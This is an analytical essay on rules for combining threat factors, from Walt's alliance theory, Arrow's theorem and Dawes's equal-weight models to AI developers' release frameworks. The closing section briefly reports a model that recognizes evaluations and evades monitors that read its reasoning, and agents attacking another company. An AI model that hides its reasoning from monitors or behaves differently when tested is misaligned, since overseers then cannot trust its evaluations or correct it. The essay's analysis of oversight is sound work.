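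An index like this could help someone find an aggregation rule, though it does not contain one. It gives a yearly score for how threatening each country seemed to Americans. A researcher could look for the combination of power, proximity, offensive capability and intentions that best reproduces those scores, then use it to predict alliances. This would avoid the problem in Grieco's formula, where nobody had measured *k* separately from the decisions it was meant to explain.

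A rule estimated from American texts would still only describe how Americans write about threats. Officials exaggerate dangers when they want a larger budget and play them down when they want a deal. The United States is also an odd country to generalize from, with two oceans and no strong neighbours, so the estimated weights might apply poorly to a country like Jordan.

### Schweller's balance of interests

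Schweller's alternative to Walt's theory, balance of interests, starts with what the state choosing an ally wants. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, he argued that compatible political goals matter more to alliances than imbalances of power or threat. Vasquez saw this as one more realist revision, but Schweller's theory does contain something like a rule.

Schweller compared what a state would sacrifice to defend what it has with what it would sacrifice to get more, and named the resulting types after animals. Lions will sacrifice a lot to keep their possessions but little to add to them. Lambs will sacrifice little for either. Jackals will sacrifice a lot to defend what they have and even more to expand, and they tend to follow a stronger aggressor for a share of the gains. Wolves value what they covet far more than what they own and will take enormous risks to get it.

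Walt expected more aggressive intentions to drive other states away. For Schweller, this holds for states satisfied with the existing order, but a state that also wants to overturn that order may find a more aggressive state a more attractive partner. No set of positive weights on Walt's four sources of threat can express this, because the direction of the effect depends on which state is judging the intentions.

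Hungary lost about two-thirds of its territory after the First World War. In 1938 and 1940, Germany and Italy awarded it parts of Czechoslovakia and Romania, and in November 1940 it joined their pact with Japan. By then Germany was very strong, very close, very well armed and plainly aggressive. Walt could say Hungary joined because it was weak and exposed and had no useful ally, while Schweller could say it joined because Germany was helping it recover land. Hungary's territorial claims were public long before Hitler came to power, so a historian can establish them without looking at which side it chose, which is an advantage over inferring a government's fears from its alliances.

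Under the resulting rule, a government first considers whose goals are compatible with its own, then weighs power and danger only among the remaining options. This settles many cases in which Walt's sources of threat conflict, but not which of two dissatisfied states a satisfied state should oppose first. In the winter of 1939–40, Britain was at war with Germany when the Soviet Union, then Germany's partner, invaded Finland. British and French leaders planned an expedition to help the Finns, which might have put them at war with both Germany and the Soviet Union. Britain's interest in preserving the existing order did not determine which of the two to oppose first. To decide, Britain had to weigh their power, distance, forces and aims, and the rule does not specify how to combine these.

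### Power and hostility together

Some later scholars read Walt as saying that one state becomes a threat to another only when it is both stronger and apparently hostile. This theory is much more definite than the one Walt wrote.

One of the gates compares the two states' power, so the same country may be a threat to one neighbour and not to another. If the invented small country has a power score of 0.3, C is weaker and doesn't count as a threat, however hostile C may be. If the small country also ignores any state that scores below 0.3 on intentions, A is excluded too, and only B remains. For a smaller country with a power score of 0.1 and the same intentions cutoff, both B and C would be threats.

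This rule fits Canada's alliance with the United States, but not the American response to Gaddafi's much weaker Libya. It also can't rank two states that are both stronger and hostile, so it doesn't determine whether a government would pick the stronger of the two, the more hostile or the nearer.

### A different answer at each stage

Scholars have also tried to combine power, threat and interest by placing them in a sequence. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, divided the growth of an alignment into early, moderate and advanced stages, with seven indicators to show how far two states' alignment has progressed. He placed the balances of power, threat and interest along those stages as reasons for states to move from one to the next.

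A sequence can stand in for weights, but it can be turned into a rule in more than one way. Each balance might be a condition for reaching the next stage, so that two states whose interests clash at the relevant stage get no further even if they share a terrifying enemy. Or the incentives might add up, so that a severe enough threat makes up for a clash of interests. China and the United States in the 1970s would be a good pair to study, since they had a common enemy and very different aims. Korolev presented the causal part of his model as hypothetical and in need of further testing, and said that the model as a whole should not be treated as a complete causal theory.

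The stages themselves may be the more useful part. Korolev found more than 30 definitions of "alliance" in the literature, and criticized Walt for using "alliance" and "alignment" interchangeably without giving indicators for either. Scholars have called China and Russia an "axis of convenience", an "entente" and a "romance". Testing an aggregation rule means comparing its ranking of threats with what governments did. If one scholar records China and Russia as allies against the United States and another records them as occasional partners, they can apply the same rule to the same facts and disagree about whether it worked.

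Formal treaties do not solve this. Korolev argued that two frightened governments can sign a treaty quickly, but that their armed forces need years of practice before they can fight together. So a researcher who treats the signing of a treaty as the response to a threat will sometimes record a swift reaction when military cooperation had barely begun.

### Adding or multiplying in people's heads

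Experiments can test the form of the rule more directly because the experimenter controls the sources of threat. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (2007), by David Rousseau and Rocío Garcia-Retamero, reports experiments with participants in the United States and Spain. They varied how strong another state was compared with the participant's own and how far the two shared an identity. Shared identity made the other state seem less threatening. Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero were interested in how the two factors work together, since a military disadvantage might alarm people less when the stronger state seems to share their identity.

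Shared identity is not the same as peaceful intentions, though people probably infer one from the other. The design matters here because a factorial experiment, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, can show whether people add the factors or multiply them. The psychologist Norman Anderson developed this kind of test from the 1960s onwards, for judgments unrelated to foreign policy.

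Suppose participants rate nine imaginary states, combining three levels of power (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) with three levels of aggressive intentions (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). The ratings below are what three different rules would produce.

| Rule | Intentions | Low power | Medium power | High power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
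| Product | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Gate: intentions at least 0.3, then power | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate: intentions at least 0.3, then power | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gate: intentions at least 0.3, then power | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Each row can be plotted as a line, with power on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. Under the average, going from low to high power adds 0.20 to the rating whatever the state's intentions, so the three lines are parallel. Under the product, the same increase in power adds 0.04 for the friendliest state, 0.20 for the middle one and 0.36 for the most hostile, so the lines spread apart as power rises. Under the gate, the friendliest state's line is flat along the bottom, and the other two lines are identical.

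The third level of intentions is worth the extra trouble because it distinguishes a product from a gate. With only a very friendly state and a very hostile one, both rules give one nearly flat line and one steep line. Only a product puts the middle state's line between the other two.

This test assumes that people use the rating scale evenly. If they become reluctant to give higher ratings as they approach the top, even someone who adds will produce lines that converge. Replacing the ratings in the product rows with their logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes those lines parallel. A researcher who trusts only the order of the ratings therefore can't tell adding from multiplying. Anderson answered that parallel lines are evidence both that people add and that they use the scale evenly, since two errors would rarely cancel exactly.

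Some patterns survive any rescaling that keeps the ratings in order. The gate's flat line stays flat because equal ratings stay equal, so no rescaling can make it parallel to a rising line. Lines that cross also still cross. Schweller's theory predicts crossing lines if the experimenter varies the observer as well as the state being observed, since greater aggression should repel a lion and may attract a wolf.

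### What recent surveys can show

Many recent experiments were designed to answer other questions. In *External Threats and Support for International Security Cooperation*, Becker, DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2024) found that giving people in Japan information about the threat of war increased their support for security cooperation, whether the proposed partner was Australia, India, South Korea or the United States. This is good evidence that a greater sense of threat makes the public keener on allies, as Walt's theory requires. But threat is a single variable in the experiment, so the results cannot show how people combine power, distance and intentions into a sense of threat.

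Conjoint experiments look more promising. They show each participant profiles with many features that vary at random, so one study can include several sources of threat. Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo used one in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021) to study how people judge whether a country will stand firm in a dispute. American participants relied heavily on the country's capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. They also thought democracies were less resolute than autocracies. Resolve is only part of threat, but it is the part that Glenn Snyder thought Walt had not clearly separated from capability.

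Conjoint studies usually report the effect of each feature averaged across all the others, which can hide the rule people use to combine them. In the table of invented ratings, going from low to high power adds 0.20 on average under both the product rule and the averaging rule. A study that reported only this number could not distinguish people who barely care how strong a friendly state is from people who care about strength equally in friendly and hostile states. Researchers who have already run such experiments could often check which rule fits their data, if they collected enough answers for each combination of features.

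If a well-designed study found that people multiply power by hostility, it would describe how the public perceives threats. To predict alliances, researchers would also have to show that foreign policymakers judge threats in the same way and are free to act on their judgments, which Finland's leaders hardly were in 1948.

A rule that matched leaders' perceptions could still be a poor guide to danger. The rule that best described Nehru's thinking in the 1950s would have predicted India's diplomacy but missed the danger from China. Leeds and Savun's gates come instead from research on which states actually fight, so using them to explain alliances assumes that governments judge danger roughly as well as the researchers do. Testing a rule as a measure of real danger would require comparing its rankings with later attacks. Alliances complicate that test too, because a state that ranked first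 and never attacked may have been harmless, or its neighbours' alliances may have deterred it.

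## Can a list of factors without weights still support sound judgments?

Scientists choosing between theories, like governments ranking threats, weigh considerations that can conflict and have no agreed formula for combining them. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists can still choose for good reasons without one. His argument is probably the best defence of leaving the weights unspecified.

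Kuhn thought that scientists share five criteria for a good theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new discoveries. But he thought scientists can disagree about what each criterion means in a particular case and about which matters more when two conflict.

His main example was the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the sun there. Copernicus's system was at first no more accurate, and it clashed with the accepted physics, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. It was simpler in only one sense. It needed one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the planets' movements, while Ptolemy's needed two. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as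 much work in either system.

Two astronomers could therefore accept all five criteria and still choose different theories, and Kuhn did not consider this irrational. Such disagreement was even useful. Copernicus's system became more accurate only when Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, and Kepler had adopted it for reasons other than accuracy. If every astronomer had followed a formula that put accuracy and consistency first, the theory might have been forgotten.

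Much of this applies to governments. Two ministers in Jordan in 1956 could have agreed on all the facts about Egypt and Israel and disagreed about which was more dangerous, without either being foolish. (They would have had less use for the disagreement than the astronomers did, since a country can't easily try out both alliances.)

Unlike the ministers, Walt has to predict what they will choose. Kuhn was not trying to predict which astronomers would follow Copernicus. Suppose someone proposed that scientists always adopt the best theory by Kuhn's five criteria, but nobody could say beforehand which criteria would matter most. Whichever theory the astronomers had adopted, that person could have said it was the best by their standards. Kuhn's defence therefore shows that a government can be reasonable without fixed weights, but not that a theory about governments can be tested without them.

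### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn thought that scientists could use many different formulas and that nothing singled out one as correct. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the more worrying possibility that no formula is acceptable.

He borrowed a result about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' rankings of several options into one overall ranking. Okasha treated each scientific criterion as a voter whose ballot ranks the theories, say from simplest to least simple. Walt's sources of threat fit the same framework, with each source ranking the states from most to least threatening. Arrow's four conditions then become:

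- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate sources.
- Weak Pareto: if one state ranks above another on every source, it also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two states depends only on how each source ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single source decides the order of every pair of states that differ on it.

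Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a consistent overall ranking. A ranking is consistent if X ranks above Z whenever X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z.

Ranking threats by majority vote among the factors can give inconsistent results. Suppose three states, X, Y and Z, have equal offensive capability. From most to least threatening, the order is X, Y, Z on power, Y, Z, X on proximity, and Z, X, Y on intentions. X ranks above Y on two of these three factors, Y ranks above Z on two, and Z ranks above X on two, so a small country facing all three states cannot rank them by majority.

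Awarding points for position avoids the circle but breaks the independence condition. Suppose each state gets two points for ranking first on a source of threat, one for second and none for third. If the order is X, Y, Z on power and proximity, and Y, X, Z on the other two sources, X and Y have six points each, and a change in Z alone can break the tie. If Z becomes stronger than Y but remains weaker than X, Y loses a point and X becomes the main threat. If Z instead becomes more aggressive than X but remains less aggressive than Y, X loses a point and Y becomes the main threat.

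A rule can also escape the circle by giving up non-dictatorship. An analyst could rank states by power and use the other sources of threat only to break ties, which would be close to Waltz's theory. Okasha discussed the scientific version, in which the theory that fits the data better always wins and simplicity only breaks ties. He objected that data contain errors, so a slightly better fit may reflect only those errors. Similarly, ranking threats this way would put a state with a 1% lead in measured power above a far more hostile one, even though estimates of national power are not accurate to 1%.

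With only two options, majority voting meets all four conditions. Kuhn's examples tend to involve two options, as Okasha noted, and so does Walt's best example. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union was ahead on three sources of threat and the United States on one, so counting sources would give Walt the result he wanted. But four sources can split evenly, and the two-option result doesn't cover Jordan, which had three states to worry about.

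### Scores that can be compared

Okasha did not conclude that science is irrational. He thought the most promising way to avoid that conclusion came from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that Arrow's rule uses very little information. A ranking shows that a voter puts one option ahead of another, but not by how much, and it gives no way to compare the gap on one voter's ballot with the gap on another's.

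Sen showed that no rule meets Arrow's conditions if the gaps on each ballot are meaningful but can't be compared across ballots. The same problem would arise for Walt, even with perfect scales of hostility and power, if he couldn't compare a lead on one with a lead on the other.

Okasha gave two examples from statistics in which such comparisons are possible. In one, Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, multiply a hypothesis's prior probability (how likely it was before the new evidence) by its likelihood (how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true). If one hypothesis has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.2, and another has 0.3 for both, the products are 0.12 and 0.09, so the first is ahead. If the second hypothesis had a likelihood of 0.5 instead, its product would be 0.15 and it would be ahead, although the rankings on both criteria would be the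 same. The rule can compare the hypotheses because it uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order.

His other example, the Akaike criterion, helps statisticians choose between curves of different complexity. It takes the logarithm of a curve's likelihood and subtracts one for each adjustable number in the curve's formula, so an extra adjustable number improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one. This sets an exchange rate between fit and simplicity, and statisticians have arguments for that rate that don't depend on a preference for simple curves.

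Sources of threat, such as a shorter distance or a more hostile government, could also be measured in the same units if an analyst could say how much each changes the chance of an attack or the damage it would do. Walt never offered such a conversion, and it would require evidence about which states attack whom.

If every criterion has a true zero and no negative values, an analyst can compare percentage changes without putting the criteria on one scale. Some aggregation rules, including the product rule, then meet all four conditions. But aggressive intentions have no obvious zero, so it is unclear what a 20% increase in them would mean.

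Even when comparable scores are available, many rules meet Arrow's conditions, so someone still has to choose one. Okasha acknowledged that his way around Arrow's impossibility result may lead back to Kuhn's problem of having too many rules.

### Replies to Okasha

In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) answered two philosophers who had criticized him from opposite sides. One of them, Jacob Stegenga, accepted that Arrow's theorem could threaten theory choice, but argued that scientists can rarely compare criteria in the way Sen's solution requires. Okasha largely agreed, saying he had claimed only that the solution works in some cases.

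Michael Morreau argued that the theorem never applied. He reasoned that a theory's simplicity is part of what the theory is, so if Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it could not have been otherwise. A rule for choosing between them doesn't need to handle the reverse case, so requiring an unrestricted domain is too strong. Okasha conceded this but noted that the impossibility also arises in many narrower domains, and that nobody had shown whether it arises in this one. The economist John Weymark had settled for him the special case of two criteria that allow no ties. Some rules meet the other conditions in that case, but among any three theories, the order of at least one pair depends on a single criterion.

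Proximity looks like Walt's equivalent of simplicity. The Soviet Union was nearer to Finland than the United States was, and no plausible change of policy could have reversed that. A rule for Finland alone could ignore the reverse order, but Walt wanted a theory for every country, and the United States was the nearer of the two to Mexico.

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, similarly argues that scientists need one rule that they can use for many sets of theories, even if the facts about each set are fixed. He proposes replacing rankings with grades such as "good" and "fair", using the same grades for every criterion. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, by Wulf Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich, had also proposed shared verbal grades as a way around the impossibility. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees that the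 problem comes from missing information but denies that the information is missing from the rule's inputs.

Boyer-Kassem shows that once scientists supply grades, infinitely many rules meet conditions much like Arrow's. He prefers one called Majority Judgment, which gives each theory the median of its grades. If two theories have the same median, the one with higher grades on either side of it wins or, failing that, the one whose grades are closer together. In his example, an astronomer grades Ptolemy good on accuracy, good on consistency and fair on simplicity, and Copernicus good, bad and very good. Both medians are "good", and Ptolemy wins because his grades are closer together. Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double, so the result still depends on the weights.

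Majority Judgment can produce the odd result that the same state ranks as both the most threatening in a group and the safest. In the earlier example of low, medium and high scores, A and C each had two highs and two lows, while B was medium on everything. B ranks as the most threatening because its grades are closest together. If the analyst grades the same states for safety instead, so that every high becomes a low and every low a high, B ranks as the safest for the same reason.

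Using shared grades also requires weighing the factors against each other first. An official who rates one country "high" on proximity and another "high" on aggression, and means the same amount of danger by both, has already judged that level of proximity to be as dangerous as that level of aggression.

### When equal weights beat the experts

A crude rule for combining the factors may be good enough. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared expert predictions with weighted sums of the same information. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes, while an "improper" one sets them some other way, such as making them all equal.

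Dawes first standardized the factors, restating each score as its distance from the average, in units of how widely the scores vary. The raw numbers are not comparable. In his example, serious applicants to graduate school had test scores between 500 and 800 and college grades between 3.0 and 4.0, so adding them would have made the grades almost irrelevant.

The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan fixed only the direction of each factor and drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. The regression column shows how well weights fitted to some cases predicted the outcomes of others.

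| Prediction | Experts or judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

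Equal weights beat the average judge in every row of the table, and in three rows they also beat the fitted weights. Dawes found few individual judges who did better than equal weights. In the first study, only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists did. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, since the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students in that study.

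Fitted weights can predict worse than equal weights because a small sample makes them unreliable. Dawes reported that researchers need about 15 or 20 cases per factor before fitted weights do better on new cases. For Walt's four sources of threat, that would mean 60 to 80 reasonably independent alliances. The twelve countries that founded NATO in 1949 would not count as twelve independent cases, because their decisions to join were linked.

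Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing what to look at and at judging each item, but bad at putting the items together. In one study he cited, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the recorded features did.

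Two factors can be enough for a sound prediction, even without weights. Dawes and John Howard tried to predict whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happily married couples, only 2 argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a later group of 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated at 0.40 with how happy they said they were, though neither count was a significant predictor by itself.

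Dawes also recommended equal weights for decisions in which nobody can measure success. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that would stop people more reliably, and opponents said the proposed bullet would cause worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which factors mattered to them and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each factor. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the factors equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping people and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

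This success is weaker evidence for equal weights than it looks, because the new bullet dominated the old one and any sensible weights would have favoured the change. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet dominated.

### Formulas, experts and checklists

Later reviews covered many more studies than the handful Dawes had. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues compared mechanical prediction, which combines data by a fixed procedure, with clinical prediction, which relies on judgment, across studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. By one count, 63 studies favoured mechanical prediction, 8 favoured clinicians, and 65 found little difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical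 Judgment Project* (2006), which drew on 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

Experts often do about as well as a formula but seldom better. In the 8 studies in which clinicians did better, they tended to have more information than the formula used. A historian who has read a government's private papers may have the same advantage over a table of four scores. Many of the mechanical methods used weights fitted to past cases, so these reviews support fixed rules more strongly than they support equal weights.

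Some assessors consider a list of factors and then make an overall judgment themselves, as AI developers often do when assessing risk. The best-known example in psychiatry is the HCR-20, a checklist for judging whether someone is likely to be violent. Christopher Webster and colleagues in Canada first published it in 1995, and its third version appeared in 2013. Its name comes from its twenty factors, of which ten are historical, such as earlier violence, five are clinical and concern the person's current state of mind, and five are about risk management and concern future circumstances, such as whether the person will have support.

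In the second version of the HCR-20, assessors score each factor 0, 1 or 2. Researchers often add the scores up, for a total out of 40, but the instrument's designers did not intend the total to determine the risk rating. The assessor considers how the factors combine in the particular case, then rates the person's risk of violence as low, moderate or high. Someone with a modest total can still receive a high rating, for example if he has credibly threatened to kill his brother.

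Dawes warned against something close to this. He argued that when a university admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, an assessor who raises one patient's rating because of a threat may have missed a similar threat by another patient. Assessors reduce this danger by considering the same twenty factors for everyone, but the final adjustment still depends on what they happen to notice.

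Even so, the HCR-20's users have two advantages over Walt. They score every factor before giving an overall rating, which keeps them from forgetting the ones that don't fit their conclusion. They also give the rating before anyone knows what the person will do, so it can turn out to be wrong. Walt already knew who had allied with whom when he judged the threats.

### Do Walt's four sources meet the conditions?

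Equal weights work well when analysts know the direction of each factor's effect and the factors tend to rise together. Analysts should also have outcomes to check the weights against, although Dawes was willing to use equal weights without them.

Walt's theory may not meet Dawes's condition about direction. Each source usually makes a state more threatening, but Dawes required the direction to stay the same whatever the values of the other factors, and power may fail that test. More power makes a hostile neighbour more dangerous, but it may make a trusted friend a better protector and therefore less of a worry. Many Poles, for example, would feel less safe if the United States became weaker. A weighted sum with a positive weight on power can't represent this, whatever the size of the weight.

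The direction of a factor's effect is even less certain for alliances. Walt himself thought power could attract weak states as well as repel them, and the dissatisfied states Schweller describes may prefer an aggressive partner. If a factor has the opposite effect on some governments, weighting it equally with the others makes predictions about those governments worse.

A short calculation shows why it matters whether the factors rise together. Take two standardized factors, X and Y, and two analysts who disagree about them. One counts Y double and uses X + 2Y, and the other counts X double and uses 2X + Y. If *r* is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between the analysts' totals is

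(4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*)

When *r* is 0.5, the correlation between the two analysts' scores is about 0.93, so they will mostly agree. When the factors are unrelated, it is 0.80, the figure Dawes gave. But it drops to 0.50 when *r* is −0.5, and to zero when *r* is −0.8, so that knowing one analyst's scores doesn't help predict the other's.

Of Walt's four sources, only power and offensive capability tend to rise together. The correlations are probably even lower among the states that a government actually worries about. Governments rarely worry about a country that is weak, distant and friendly, so a weak country that worries them is likely to be close or hostile, and a friendly one is likely to be strong. This selection lowers the correlations even if the sources are unrelated across the world. Dawes described the same problem among graduate students, since a university that admits someone with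 poor grades has usually done so because of a strength elsewhere. The invented states A and C are an extreme case, which is why small changes in the weights reversed their order.

Equal weights still gave the best predictions of how admitted students would turn out, so negative correlations do not necessarily make equal weights unreliable. But a university can admit a few of the wrong students and still have a good class, while a government that needs to know its main threat has to get the top of the list right. The ellipses in Dawes's table show how a sum can do well on average and still get the top wrong. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's true value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the results, yet a plain sum of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. For states A, B and C, however, an equally weighted sum put C first and a product put B first.

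Alliances are on record, so a researcher can check whether equal weights predict them. Checking whether the weights measure danger is much harder, because alliances can deter the attacks that would reveal it. Dawes's answer was that people who can't measure success still have to decide, and that equal weights are a better bet than intuition, which is reasonable advice for a foreign ministry.

Walt's theory can also be tested with equal weights, because the predictions only have to be checked against the alliances states formed. A researcher would standardize the four sources of threat across all the states in a region, add them up for each state, and record which state scored highest before looking at what its neighbours did. If the neighbours regularly allied with that state against the others, and they were neither weak nor short of other allies, Walt would have to give up either the equal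 weights or the theory.

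## How do AI developers and regulators combine risk factors today?

Companies that build AI models face a version of Walt's problem whenever they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. They consider the model's capability, propensity and exposure. Capability is what the model can do when someone makes it try, such as finding flaws in a bank's software. Propensity is how often it does something, such as lying about its work, under given conditions without being made to. Exposure is the access, tools and deployment through which it could cause harm. A model with ten users and no internet connection has much less exposure than one that runs in millions of browsers.

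These correspond loosely to offensive capability, aggressive intentions and proximity, and they can conflict in the same way. For example, one model may be very capable but well behaved and tightly restricted, while another is less capable but erratic and widely available on phones.

Developers have some advantages over a foreign ministry. They can run a model thousands of times, take away its tools or retrain it, and they seldom have to decide which of several models is the most dangerous. But they still have to decide whether a particular model, with its safeguards, is acceptable, and that requires a rule for combining the risk factors and a threshold for acceptable risk.

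### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the first category, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or, with the right equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

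This is a gate rule. A model that reaches High in one category needs safeguards against that category's risks before release, even if it rates low in the other two. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

A gate suits these risks fairly well. Being bad at hacking doesn't make a model less useful to someone making a pathogen, so there is little reason to let a low score in one category offset a high score in another. OpenAI used to apply the maximum rule openly, giving each model an overall rating equal to its highest category rating. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium overall because the model was medium in persuasion, though low in the other three categories. The current framework has no overall level, and OpenAI has dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions.

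OpenAI uses a stricter test to choose which capabilities to track, and a capability must meet all five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion didn't meet all five, so OpenAI now handles it outside the framework, and it doesn't affect whether a model counts as High. Requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude a danger simply because nobody has worked out how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories partly for such cases.

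### What happens after a model passes the gate

The gates are less automatic than they look. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sets indicative pass marks beforehand. It tests a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. This keeps one propensity, the tendency to refuse, out of the capability measurement.

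The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a closer study. Its finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

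If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the group to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The group considers how capable the model is, the ways that capability could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework gives no weights for these factors and no other rule for combining them.

Propensity and exposure mostly come in at this second stage. Suppose OpenAI wants to show that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, would not cause a catastrophe. It could argue that the model can't carry out long tasks on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the access it would need. Any one of these arguments would be enough if it were certain, much as a single zero makes the whole result zero under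 the product rule.

None of these protections is certain to work, so OpenAI relies on several at once. Using several helps less if they tend to fail together. If three protections each fail in 10% of dangerous situations and the failures are independent, all three fail in 1 in 1,000 of those situations. If the same weakness causes every failure, all three fail in 1 in 10.

There is some reason to worry that alignment tests and monitors share weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing evaluations and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well in the alignment tests and hide its reasoning from the monitors afterwards. In that case, good test results would be weak evidence of how much OpenAI needs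 the monitors.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives more guidance than Walt did on how to weight different factors. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxing (running the model in an isolated environment) because it is less sure of the model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains broader access. OpenAI thus explains when the weights shift and in which direction, but not by how much, and its staff still have to judge at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

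Besides new test results, another company's behaviour or evidence that a safeguard is failing could change the verdict. If a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax the safeguards it requires for its own model, which could then become acceptable without being changed. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

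OpenAI is revising these rules. Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and early evidence then suggested that one of its upcoming models might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a new framework was on its way. By her account, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. That is a lot, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes the monitoring necessary.

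The April 2025 version still seems to be in force. Posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an updated Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. The findings on GPT-6.2 that Mowshowitz quotes still use the old thresholds. They rate GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two categories, with no overall rating.

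OpenAI's framework specified when to halt development at Critical, the top level of its scale, but left the conditions for resuming to be written later. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards it thought necessary.

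### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also begins with capability. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes additional precautions. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the previous version, it explained that it must review a model before external launch if the model reaches a relevant critical level. The review requires a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that can do advanced AI research, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use, since such a model could cause harm before any customer had access to it. Exposure therefore affects when the review takes place as well as its result.

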